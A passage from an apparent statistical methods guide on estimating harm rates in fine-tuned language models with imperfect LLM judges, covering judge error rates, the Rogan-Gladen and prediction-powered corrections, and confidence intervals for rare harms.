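These errors changed conclusions. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest flagged rate of all the attacks, but it had the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. Like any-of-k scoring, best-of-N gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless response.

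The headline figure needs care, however, because the researchers labelled only the responses that another judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged. They did this to save money, and it removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right. It also means that a judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would score exactly 50%, because it would flag everything in the balanced set. The invented judge is right about 96% of ordinary responses from the starting model, but it would also score 50% on a balanced sample of responses it had flagged itself. So the audit measures how well one judge can correct another's false alarms, which is much harder than judging ordinary responses. It can't measure how often any of the judges misses harm that StrongREJECT passed.

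The gaps between models and attacks are better evidence, since guessing scores 50% in every cell. But an average cell contains about 137 responses, so much of a 13-point gap between two cells could be due to chance, especially if someone searched dozens of cells for large gaps. Errors in the labels are unlikely to explain the low scores, because a perfect judge would still score 95% if 5% of the labels were wrong.

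The paper gives 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. But 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. StrongREJECT's precision on these responses was 22% if the percentages are swapped, or 78% if the counts are. The paper also notes that the number of responses falls as the harm score rises, which fits 22% better. Anyone quoting the figure should check the paper's latest version first.

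The audit is a strong reason to read the flagged responses in a fine-tuning study, but it is weaker evidence that judges are useless.

### Why good validation scores don't carry over

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Llama Guard 3 agreed with the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 responses, with a kappa of 0.90. It was also one of the four judges in the Coin Flip audit, where their average accuracy was below 60%. Both results can be right, because accuracy and kappa depend on the mix of responses as well as on the judge. The table applies the invented judge, with sensitivity 0.85 and specificity 0.96, to three mixes.

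| Harm rate | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.9% | 0.28 | 18% |
| 4% | 95.6% | 0.58 | 47% |
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 96% |

A developer who validated this judge on a balanced set would report a kappa of 0.81, which would reassure most readers, and then use the judge on data where its kappa is 0.28. If the developer calculated kappa separately for the two models, the judge would seem to perform better on the fine-tuned model, although only the harm rate changed.

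Accuracy is misleading when harm is rare, since a judge that flagged nothing would score 99% on the starting model. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) gives a real example from a search for flawed items in a grammar test. A panel of language models judged 95% of the items correctly but found only 11% of the flawed ones. Three people judged 92% correctly and found 46% of the flawed ones.

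Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it is hard to interpret when one label is much more common than the others. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, the raters agreed on 85.2% of the coherence labels, but kappa was only 0.24 because nearly every response was coherent. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental-health chatbots, a language model and two experts agreed on 78% to 87% of responses, with kappas of 0.33 to 0.39. The paper describes the percentages as strong alignment and the kappas as fair agreement.

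Comparing the judge with people can also mislead. *Intent Laundering* (2026) concludes that a judge is reliable because it matched the consensus of three experts on 90% of safety labels, while pairs of experts matched each other on only 82%. But a consensus contains fewer errors than one person's labels. If each expert were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, pairs would agree on 82% of labels, and a fourth expert of the same quality would match the consensus on 88%. By this estimate, the judge was about as good as one more expert, which is respectable but less impressive than the comparison with 82% suggests.

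Sensitivity and specificity also vary with the kind of response. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges of whether web-browsing agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest, so error rates measured on an agent with short runs would be wrong for one with long runs. Medical researchers call a related problem spectrum bias. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that studies which recruit sick and healthy people separately tend to include more clear-cut cases than doctors see in practice. A developer who tests a judge's sensitivity on blatant jailbreak responses, because they are easy to collect, will overestimate how well it catches a fine-tuned model's partly compliant ones.

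Even an accurate judge may not reduce the number of human labels needed. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models mark each other's answers to exam questions. They compared two ways of estimating a model's score to the same precision: having people mark a random sample of its answers, or using human labels to measure a judge's error rates and then correcting its verdicts. Using a judge required fewer human labels for only 6 of 56 pairs of models. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when marking GPT-5.5, but measuring its error rates would have taken four times as many labels as marking answers directly. By the same formula, the invented judge would require about six times as many at a 1% harm rate. Human labels are more useful when people use the judge's verdicts to choose which responses to read.

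### Errors in the human labels

So far, this section has treated the human labels as correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) states this assumption explicitly, and treats disagreement between labelers as either absent or resolved by a protocol fixed in advance.

When harm is rare, even a few human labelling errors can make the judge's sensitivity look much lower than it is. Suppose a careful labeller recognises 90% of harmful responses and wrongly calls 1% of harmless ones harmful. Among the 10,000 responses, this person would correctly label 90 as harmful and wrongly label another 99 as harmful. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's, it flags about 77 of the first group and 4 of the second. Its apparent sensitivity is therefore 81/189, or 0.43, when the true figure is 0.85. Its apparent specificity would hardly change.

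Labelling errors matter most in the sample of unflagged responses. Among 500 of them, the labeller would mark about five harmless responses as harmful and find at most one or two harmful ones that the judge missed. Each response has a weight of 19, so the five mistakes would add nearly 100 false positives to the estimated number of harmful responses, about as many as there really are.

A second labeller removes most of this error. If a response counts as harmful only when two such labellers independently call it harmful, they would mislabel one harmless response in the 10,000, and the judge's apparent sensitivity would be 0.84. Real labellers' errors overlap more than this calculation assumes, because the same responses tend to confuse everybody, but an expert's time is still best spent on a second reading of every response that anyone calls harmful.

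When human labellers make the same errors as the judge, the judge seems more accurate than it is. For example, if both mistake convincing but useless instructions for harmful ones, the labels will match the judge's false alarms. Adding more labellers who make the same mistake won't reveal the problem.

### Estimating error rates without a perfect standard

Veterinary researchers often have several imperfect tests for an infection and no way to establish which animals really have it. In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that two tests can be enough, given two populations. Each population yields four counts: both tests positive, only the first, only the second, and neither. If θ is the share infected, the chance that both are positive is

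P(both positive) = Se₁·Se₂·θ + (1 − Sp₁)·(1 − Sp₂)·(1 − θ)

and the other three have similar formulas. The four chances add up to 1, so each population supplies three independent equations. Two populations supply six, which is enough to solve for two sensitivities, two specificities and two infection rates.

Two judges applied to two models fit this scheme exactly, and it needs no human labels. But each of its assumptions is doubtful for fine-tuning. The two populations must have different infection rates. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, a study of a parasite in African livestock, was meant to compare live animals with slaughtered ones, but had to merge the groups because infection was about equally common in both. A developer whose fine-tuning left the harm rate unchanged would have the same problem. The method also assumes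 that each test has the same error rates in both populations, which is what the developer wants to check.

The tests must also be conditionally independent, meaning that once the animal's true status is known, the result of one test gives no clue to the result of the other (*Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*). Language-model judges are far from meeting this condition. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong about 51 of roughly 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if they were independent, and the panel carried about as much information as two independent judges. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports that 14 models used to check labels all missed the same 26% of the invalid ones. A likely reason, according to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), is that the models share training data and often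 belong to the same families.

Two judges with identical errors would never disagree, so the equations would estimate both judges' error rates as zero. In the running example, the estimated harm rates would be 4.8% and 7.2%, the same as the flagged rates.

With a third judge, the developer could analyse each model separately and let the judges' error rates differ between models. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives the counting rule, by which three tests need only one population. The judges would still have to be independent. When Ameur and colleagues simulated three judges with increasingly related errors, the average error of the estimated rate grew from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. An error of 3.4 points is larger than the 3-point rise in the running example. Random human audits of 10% of the cases kept the average error at or below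 1 point throughout.

These methods also need a lot of data when specificity is high. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* estimates that a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle would need about 50,000 samples to measure a sensitivity of 70% to within 5 percentage points. Model responses cost less than blood samples from cattle, so the sample size alone wouldn't rule the method out. The dependence between judges is the greater obstacle. A developer can reduce it by using a person as one of the "tests", because a person's mistakes probably overlap less with a judge's than another language model's would.

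## Correcting the rates and the change between them

The flagged rate rises linearly with the harm rate, so anyone who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can calculate the harm rate from the flagged rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula for disease surveys in 1978. If the sensitivity and specificity are correct, it converts the developer's 19 and 29 flags into harm rates close to the true 1% and 4%. Small errors in either value can produce a negative harm rate or a change in the wrong direction.

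### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The starting point is the line p = (1 − Sp) + J·θ, where p is the flagged rate and θ the harm rate. Subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by J gives

θ̂ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The hat marks an estimate. In the running example, 19 flags in 400 is 4.75% and 29 is 7.25%, so

starting model: (0.0475 + 0.96 − 1) / 0.81 = 0.9%

fine-tuned model: (0.0725 + 0.96 − 1) / 0.81 = 4.0%

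The corrected rise is 3.1 points and the corrected ratio is 4.3. Both are much closer to the true values than the 2.5 points and 1.5 calculated from the flags alone.

That calculation used the judge's true specificity, which the developer can only estimate. The next table keeps the same flags and a sensitivity of 0.85 but varies the assumed specificity.

| Assumed specificity | Flags expected from a harmless model | Corrected rate before | Corrected rate after | Difference | Ratio |
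|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | −0.3% | 2.8% | 3.1 points | none |
| 0.955 | 18 | 0.3% | 3.4% | 3.1 points | 11 |
| 0.96 | 16 | 0.9% | 4.0% | 3.1 points | 4.3 |
| 0.97 | 12 | 2.1% | 5.2% | 3.0 points | 2.4 |
| 0.98 | 8 | 3.3% | 6.3% | 3.0 points | 1.9 |

The second column explains the pattern. At a specificity of 0.96, a completely harmless model would get 16 flags, so the starting model's corrected rate depends on only the 3 flags beyond those. At 0.95, a harmless model would get 20 flags, one more than the judge raised for the starting model, so the corrected rate is negative. The corrected ratio is (29 − 16)/(19 − 16) at 0.96 and (29 − 20)/(19 − 20) at 0.95, and the second value is meaningless as a ratio of harm rates. Sensitivity cancels out of the corrected ratio as long as it is the same for both models.

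The difference barely changes because the correction subtracts the same expected number of false alarms from both counts. The ten extra flags remain at any specificity, and specificity affects the difference only slightly, through J.

When an estimate is negative, no true rate fits both the flagged rate and the assumed error rates, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. They suspect wrong error rates or a validation set unlike the main study. In a small test, chance alone can produce a negative estimate. Even if the developer knew the specificity exactly and repeated the test with fresh responses, the starting model's corrected rate would be negative about a fifth of the time. Replacing a negative rate with zero before subtracting biases the difference. In the first row of the table, the difference would fall from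 3.1 points to 2.8.

The formula cannot recover the true rate if the judge never flags anything. Zhang and colleagues, whose ordering assistant had a quality gate that flagged no conversations, point out that no reweighting can fix this. They also show how large the correction becomes when sensitivity is poor. If a gate caught about a fifth of the defects and flagged 10% of conversations, the true defect rate would be somewhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the gate's exact sensitivity and specificity.

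### How uncertain a corrected rate is

A corrected rate inherits uncertainty from the test responses and from the validation set. Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper has a variance formula that covers both:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ̂)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ̂²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of test responses, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses in the validation set. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value.

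Suppose the judge flagged 8 of the 200 harmless responses in the developer's validation set and 34 of the 40 harmful ones. The standard errors, in percentage points, are as follows.

| Source of uncertainty | Starting model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 400 test responses | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Specificity, from 200 harmless responses | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Sensitivity, from 40 harmful responses | 0.06 | 0.3 |
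| All three combined | 2.1 | 2.3 |

Uncertainty about specificity alone adds 1.7 points for a rate near 1%. Testing more prompts would shrink only the first row. People would have to label about 9,200 harmless responses to bring the 1.7 points down to 0.25. Sensitivity hardly matters because it applies to so few responses.

Medical studies have the same problem. Edwards and colleagues correct a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The validation study used for the correction included 221 infected people but only 32 uninfected people, and one of the uninfected people tested positive. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the 32 uninfected people.

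Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticise the estimator for assuming that the test's accuracy is known with certainty. This criticism is fair for the shorter variance formula, which has only the first term, but the original paper already included the longer one.

The simplest 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it works badly when the counts are small. Chungpa Lee and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an interval that Lang and Reiczigel developed in 2014 for surveys of animal disease. It adds a few imaginary observations before doing the calculation: about two flagged and two unflagged test responses, plus one right and one wrong verdict in each half of the validation set. With tildes for the adjusted values and z = 1.96, the interval is

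θ̃ + d ± z × (standard error from the adjusted values)

d = 2z²·[θ̃·S̃e(1 − S̃e)/m̃₁ − (1 − θ̃)·S̃p(1 − S̃p)/m̃₀]

Any part of the interval below 0 or above 1 is cut off. Lee and colleagues use "positive" to mean a correct answer, but the formula has the same form when "positive" means a harmful one. In their simulations with 1,000 test responses and 200 validation responses, the interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. An interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained it, except near the few true rates at which the judge's errors cancel.

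For the developer, the intervals run from 0% to 5.3% before fine-tuning and from 0% to 8.8% after. They overlap almost completely, but that is a poor way to judge the change, because an error in the shared specificity moves both rates together. Fiedler derives the variance of the difference when both models share one set of error rates:

variance of difference = (variance of p₁ − p₀)/J² + (p₁ − p₀)²·[Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + Se(1 − Se)/m₁]/J⁴

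The second term, from the validation set, adds only 0.2 points to the standard error here. If we treat the two models' responses as independent, the rise of 3.1 points has an interval from −1.0 to 7.2. Nearly all of that width comes from having only 400 prompts.

The bootstrap avoids separate formulas. It draws new test and validation sets at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the corrected result each time, over thousands of draws. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian leanings in language models, resamples both sets this way. When two models answer the same prompts, each draw should keep both models' answers to a prompt together.

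### Whether to correct at all

Correcting a rate removes bias but adds noise, so a corrected rate can have a larger average error than the uncorrected one. Fiedler recounts that Matthias Greiner showed this in 2003.

In the running example, correcting for the judge's errors makes the starting model's rate more accurate but the difference between the models slightly less accurate. The starting model's uncorrected rate is typically off by 4.0 points, nearly all of it bias, and the corrected rate by 2.1. The uncorrected difference is typically off by 1.8 points and the corrected difference by 2.1. The judge's errors shrink the difference by only 0.57 points on average, which is small compared with the noise from 400 prompts. Correcting the difference starts to reduce its typical error at roughly 2,000 prompts per model. With fewer prompts, the main benefit of correcting it is an interval centred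 in the right place.

Papers differ in whether they present corrected rates first. *AuAu* presents them as its main results for open-ended answers. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits they were given, presents the uncorrected estimate first and the corrected one as a sensitivity analysis, a check on how much the conclusion depends on an assumption. That caution seems reasonable because *ScopeBench*'s error rates come from a pilot audit.

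Staff at Pinterest estimate every day how many views go to content that breaks the rules. As a rule of thumb, they correct the measured rate only when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of it, or when the judge's bias approaches the smallest change they want to detect (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). The invented judge's false-positive rate is more than eight-tenths of the starting model's flagged rate, so by this rule the developer should certainly correct that rate.

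### When human labels alone do better

The developer could skip the judge and have people label a random sample of each model's responses. With m labels, that estimate has a variance of θ(1 − θ)/m. Lee and colleagues compare this with using the same m labels to validate a judge, which then labels an unlimited number of responses. For large m, the corrected judge is at least as precise only if

θ(1 − θ) ≥ [(1 − θ)·Sp(1 − Sp) + θ·Se(1 − Se)] / J²

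If sensitivity and specificity both equal q, this simplifies to a range of harm rates:

1/2 − √(1/2 − 1/(4(2q − 1)²)) ≤ θ ≤ 1/2 + √(1/2 − 1/(4(2q − 1)²))

A judge with q = 0.95, which most people would call good, has a range of 6.3% to 93.7%. Below about 6%, the labels are more useful for counting harmful responses directly. For the invented judge, the two uses of the labels are equally good at a harm rate of 7.4%. That judge would need a specificity of about 0.994 to be worth correcting at a harm rate of 1%.

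Lee and colleagues checked seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

However, this condition applies to one particular use of the judge, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which uses human labels only to estimate the judge's accuracy. If people labelled a random sample of the model's own responses, those labels also provide a direct estimate of how often the model does harm, which Rogan–Gladen does not use.

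### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both kinds of evidence. People label a random sample of the responses and the judge labels everything. The flagged rate is then adjusted by the judge's average error on the labelled sample:

PPI estimate = flagged rate on unlabelled responses − (flagged rate − human harm rate) on labelled responses

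A later version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only as far as it helps:

PPI++ estimate = human harm rate on labelled responses + λ × (flagged rate on unlabelled responses − flagged rate on labelled responses)

If the labelled sample happens to contain fewer flags than the rest, it probably contains less harm too, so the estimate moves up. The number λ sets how far. At 0 the judge plays no part, and at 1 the formula is ordinary PPI. The value with the lowest variance is

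λ = [n/(n + m)] × θ(1 − θ)·J / [p(1 − p)]

where n and m are the numbers of unlabelled and labelled responses. With plenty of unlabelled responses, λ is 0.18 for the starting model and 0.46 for the fine-tuned one. One extra flag on the starting model therefore counts as less than a fifth of a harmful response, which is about the chance that the flag is right.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples PPI is at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen, and PPI++ is at least as precise as PPI. The table applies the paper's variance formulas to the invented judge, assuming a random sample of human labels and unlimited judge labels. Each figure is the variance relative to using human labels alone, so 6.0 means the method would need six times as many human labels for the same precision.

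| True harm rate | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.86 |
| 4% | 1 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.62 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Every method uses the judge effectively when the harm rate is 30%. When the rate is 1%, PPI++ reduces the number of labels needed by only 14%, and the other methods increase it.

Chen and colleagues also derive an estimator with the lowest variance that any method can reach in large samples under these assumptions. It replaces each verdict with the chance that the response is harmful given that verdict, and then corrects the average using the labelled responses:

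efficient estimate = average of μ(verdict) over all responses + average of (human label − μ(verdict)) over labelled responses

When the judge gives only a yes-or-no verdict, μ for each response is the harmful share of the labelled responses with the same verdict. The second average is then exactly zero, and the first is the weighted mean from the validation study. PPI++ gives nearly the same estimate for such a judge. When the judge gives a score, the efficient estimator can do better than PPI++ because the relationship between score and harm need not be linear.

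The choice of formula often matters less than the choice of responses to label. In the validation example with 10,000 responses, labelling 981 at random gave a typical error of 0.30 points. PPI++ would lower that only to about 0.28, while labelling every flagged response and a sample of the rest lowered it to 0.16.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, using three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each and treating a tenth of the votes as known. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and the efficient estimator. With Rogan–Gladen they were 76 to 96 points wide, and the widest ruled out almost no possible win rates. Their simulations covered only true rates of 10% and above, and rare harms are harder to estimate.

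If people label 200 random responses from the starting model, there is a 13% chance that none is harmful. If none is, PPI++ would give a harm rate of 0% with a standard error of zero. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which describes a related method that also chooses which items to label, reports that that method's intervals missed the true value far too often on a dataset of rare events. Anyone using these methods for rare harms should count the harmful responses in the labelled sample before trusting the interval.

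Another way to make better use of a few labels is to rule out implausible error rates for the judge. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) find the harm rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate that together make the observed labels most probable, while keeping the sensitivity and false-positive rate within ranges estimated from the labelled data. On SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers, this lowered the mean squared error by around 9% compared with the best existing methods. With separate error rates for responses on which the judge was more or less confident, the reduction exceeded 30% when labels were scarce. The method introduces a small bias if the ranges are wrong, mostly from mistakes in the false-positive rate when harm is rare.

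*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software that uses a judge's sensitivity and specificity to calculate how many labels a study needs, including for comparisons between two groups.

Rogan–Gladen still has one advantage, which is that the harm rate can differ between the validation set and the test. It assumes only that the judge's error rates on harmful responses and on harmless responses are the same in both. PPI++ needs labels from the model under test. Suppose the developer labelled only the starting model's responses and applied that model's λ of 0.18 to the fine-tuned model. The estimate would be 1% + 0.18 × 2.43 points, or 1.4%, when the true rate is 4%. Lee and colleagues simulated this kind of mismatch, and Rogan–Gladen was the only one of five methods that stayed unbiased.

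This makes it attractive for fine-tuning, because a developer could validate the judge once on the starting model and reuse its error rates for every fine-tuned version without collecting new human labels.

### One validation set for two models

Fiedler tested that shortcut on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The two models answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and a judge read their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Because the benchmark has an answer key, Fiedler knew each model's true accuracy. Fiedler used a third of the questions for validation and the rest for testing. For the shared version, Fiedler used labels from Qwen only, treating Qwen as an existing model and Gemma as a new one with no labels.

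The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Biology (truth: +4.8) | Maths (truth: +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
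| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |

In biology, Gemma was better by 4.8 points, but the shared correction made it look 33 points worse, with an interval far from zero. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the corrected estimate also had the wrong sign, at −21.8 points (−34.1 to −11.7). With both judges, the error was larger with the correction than without it.

Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The shared correction assumed that it accepted 98.8% of both, so it took many of Gemma's correct answers for wrong ones and put Gemma's accuracy at 24% instead of 77%. Fiedler gives a formula for the error that comes from correcting model A with error rates measured on model B:

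error = [θ_A·(Se_A − Se_B) − (1 − θ_A)·(Sp_A − Sp_B)] / J_B

A poor judge is so dangerous here because the correction divides by J_B. Fiedler shows that switching methods doesn't avoid this division. If PPI++ has to work with labels from another model, the only unbiased λ is 1/J, which makes its formula identical to Rogan–Gladen.

Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left the biology intervals about 100 points wide, because the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size, and with Mistral Large the interval did not contain the true value.

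Fiedler recommends checking J for each model and the difference between the models' J values, ΔJ. Both diagnostics showed clear problems in biology. With Mistral Large, J was close to zero for Gemma, and ΔJ was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13. In maths, the diagnostics looked fairly good. J was 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for ΔJ ran from −0.25 to 0.02, which includes zero. Yet the shared correction still produced a clear difference between two models that were practically tied. Fiedler therefore treats poor diagnostics as a reason to reject a comparison, but doesn't treat good ones as enough to accept it.

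A comparison can also be right by luck. With Mistral Large as the judge on law questions, the uncorrected rates put both models' accuracy at around 70%, when it was really 33% and 31%. The two errors were nearly equal, so the estimated difference was 2.5 points, almost exactly the true 2.6, and looking only at the difference would not have revealed how inaccurate the judge was.

When harms are rare, the difference in specificity should be reported as well as ΔJ, because ΔJ gives sensitivity and specificity the same weight. Suppose that after fine-tuning the judge's sensitivity rises from 0.85 to 0.91 while its specificity falls from 0.96 to 0.90. J is 0.81 both times, so ΔJ is zero. But if the true harm rate stays at 1%, correcting with the old error rates gives an estimate of 8.4% after fine-tuning.

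The shared correction would also enlarge the earlier false alarm, in which only specificity changed, because dividing by J turns the reported rise of 5.9 points into one of 7.3 points.

Validating the judge separately on each model would be safer but would give a wider interval. If the developer did this with 200 harmless and 40 harmful responses from each model, the interval for the 3.1-point rise would widen from (−1.0 to 7.2) to (−3.1 to 9.3), because the errors in the two specificity estimates would be independent and would no longer cancel. The narrower interval is better only if the judge has the same error rates on both models, and 200 harmless responses from each are too few to establish that. They measure the difference in specificity with a standard error of 2 points, and a true difference of 1 point would shift the result by 1.2 points.

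### Checking every flag by hand

When harm is rare, the judge flags few responses, and people can simply read them all. In the running example that means 48 responses, perhaps an afternoon's work. Suppose the readers confirm 3 of the starting model's flags and 14 of the fine-tuned model's. The ratio is

(14/400) / (3/400) = 4.7

and its 95% interval comes from the standard error of its logarithm:

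standard error of log ratio = √(1/14 − 1/400 + 1/3 − 1/400) = 0.63

interval = 4.7 × e^(±1.96 × 0.63), or about 1.4 to 16

That interval is wide, but it excludes 1. The Rogan–Gladen ratio of 4.3 has no useful interval because its denominator could easily be zero. Reading the flagged items removes the actual false alarms, rather than subtracting an estimated number of them, so uncertainty about specificity disappears.

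The judge now in effect raises no false alarms, so the ratio is right on average as long as sensitivity is the same for both models. If it isn't, the true ratio is 4.7 × Se₀/Se₁. The whole increase would be false if the judge caught 4.7 times as large a share of harmful responses after fine-tuning as before, for example 85% against 18%. A smaller difference, 85% after against 63% before, would be enough to bring the lower end of the interval down to 1. A developer who suspects that fine-tuning made harmful answers much more blatant, and so easier to catch, should take this smaller difference seriously.

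The confirmed difference, 11 responses in 400 or 2.8 points, is too small on average because it leaves out the harm the judge missed. Dividing by a sensitivity of 0.85 gives 3.2 points. A rough value for sensitivity is good enough because it has little influence on anything else in this example.

Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest use a similar check before accepting a jump in a daily rate as real. They rerun the labelling on the same items and send experts the flagged items that most influence the estimate.

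### Bias analysis without human labels

Many published studies have no human labels, and a reader can't add any. Quantitative bias analysis, a standard method in epidemiology, replaces them with stated assumptions about the judge's error rates. The analyst chooses a plausible range for each rate, draws a value at random from each range, corrects the result with those values and adds random sampling error. The analyst repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the corrected results reflects both sampling error and uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

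Correction doesn't require the original data. Lash (2007), in *Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications*, used only published figures to reanalyse a reported link between the weedkiller glyphosate and multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The published ratio was 2.6, with an interval from 0.7 to 9.4. Lash drew the sensitivity and specificity of farmers' reports of glyphosate use from a range of 0.79 to 0.87, and allowed for other differences between users and non-users. The median ratio fell to 1.5, with an interval from 0.4 to 8.9.

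For the running example, suppose a reader knows only the 19 and 29 flags and believes that the judge's specificity is between 0.94 and 0.98 and its sensitivity between 0.75 and 0.95, with all values equally likely. The result depends heavily on whether each draw uses the same error rates for both models. If it does, the corrected rise stays between 2.7 and 3.6 points before sampling error. If each draw picks separate error rates for the two models, the interval with sampling error runs from about −2.6 to 8.8 points, and about 14% of the draws show no rise. Separate draws are easier to defend after fine-tuning, but completely independent ones are probably too pessimistic, because the same judge scores both models and its errors on them should be related.

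In about 31% of these draws, the starting model's corrected rate is negative. Edwards and colleagues advise excluding combinations of error rates that don't fit the observed rate. That is too strict with 400 responses, since a judge with a specificity of 0.94 could raise only 19 flags by chance. Excluding those draws would also push the starting rate up. Goldstein and colleagues note that discarding impossible draws treats all the others as equally plausible. They weight each draw by how well it fits the data, and consider a full Bayesian analysis, which does this throughout, the proper solution.

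The same formulas can also be used to find the judge error rates that would explain the result without any change in harm. If the true harm rate stayed at 0.9%, the judge's specificity would have to fall from 0.96 to 0.935 to produce 29 flags. A change in sensitivity alone could not produce them, because even a judge that caught every harmful response from the fine-tuned model would flag only 4.9% of all its responses, far short of 7.25%. Whether the developer's reported rise is credible therefore depends on whether fine-tuning could have lowered the judge's specificity by 2.5 points. Such a drop is easy to believe if the model has begun to answer in single letters, but much less likely if it still refuses in the same words as before.

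## Small evaluation sets and rare harms

Even with a perfect judge, the count of 4 harmful responses in the running example would depend partly on chance. If a model's true harm rate is 1%, it will usually give between 1 and 8 harmful responses to a new set of 400 similar prompts. A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the rate, but the most common formula for one is unreliable when the count is this low.

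### Why the usual interval fails near zero

The normal interval adds 1.96 standard errors to the observed rate θ̂ and subtracts the same amount:

θ̂ ± 1.96 × √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n)

The formula assumes that chance is about equally likely to push the rate up or down, and it uses the observed rate to set the interval's width. But a rate near zero has little room to fall, and a count that happens to be low also makes the interval too narrow. In the 2023 experiment, Llama-2 gave one harmful response across 330 prompts before fine-tuning. The formula then gives an interval of −0.3% to 0.9%, although a rate can't be negative. With no harmful responses, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the model could never do harm.

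The Wilson interval contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, where the standard error comes from the true rate being considered. Solving for those rates gives

[θ̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 4 harmful responses in 400, the centre of the Wilson interval is (0.01 + 0.0048)/1.0096, or 1.47%, and the interval extends 1.08 percentage points either way. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities directly. Its upper end is the rate at which 4 or fewer harmful responses would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which 4 or more would occur 2.5% of the time.

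| Harmful responses in 400 | Normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.95% | 0% to 0.92% |
| 4 | 0.02% to 1.98% | 0.39% to 2.54% | 0.27% to 2.54% |
| 16 | 2.1% to 5.9% | 2.5% to 6.4% | 2.3% to 6.4% |

If the true rate is 1%, the normal interval from 400 prompts contains it 91% of the time, compared with 93% for the Wilson interval and 96% for the exact interval. When the normal interval misses the true rate, it nearly always falls below it, which makes the model look safer than it is.

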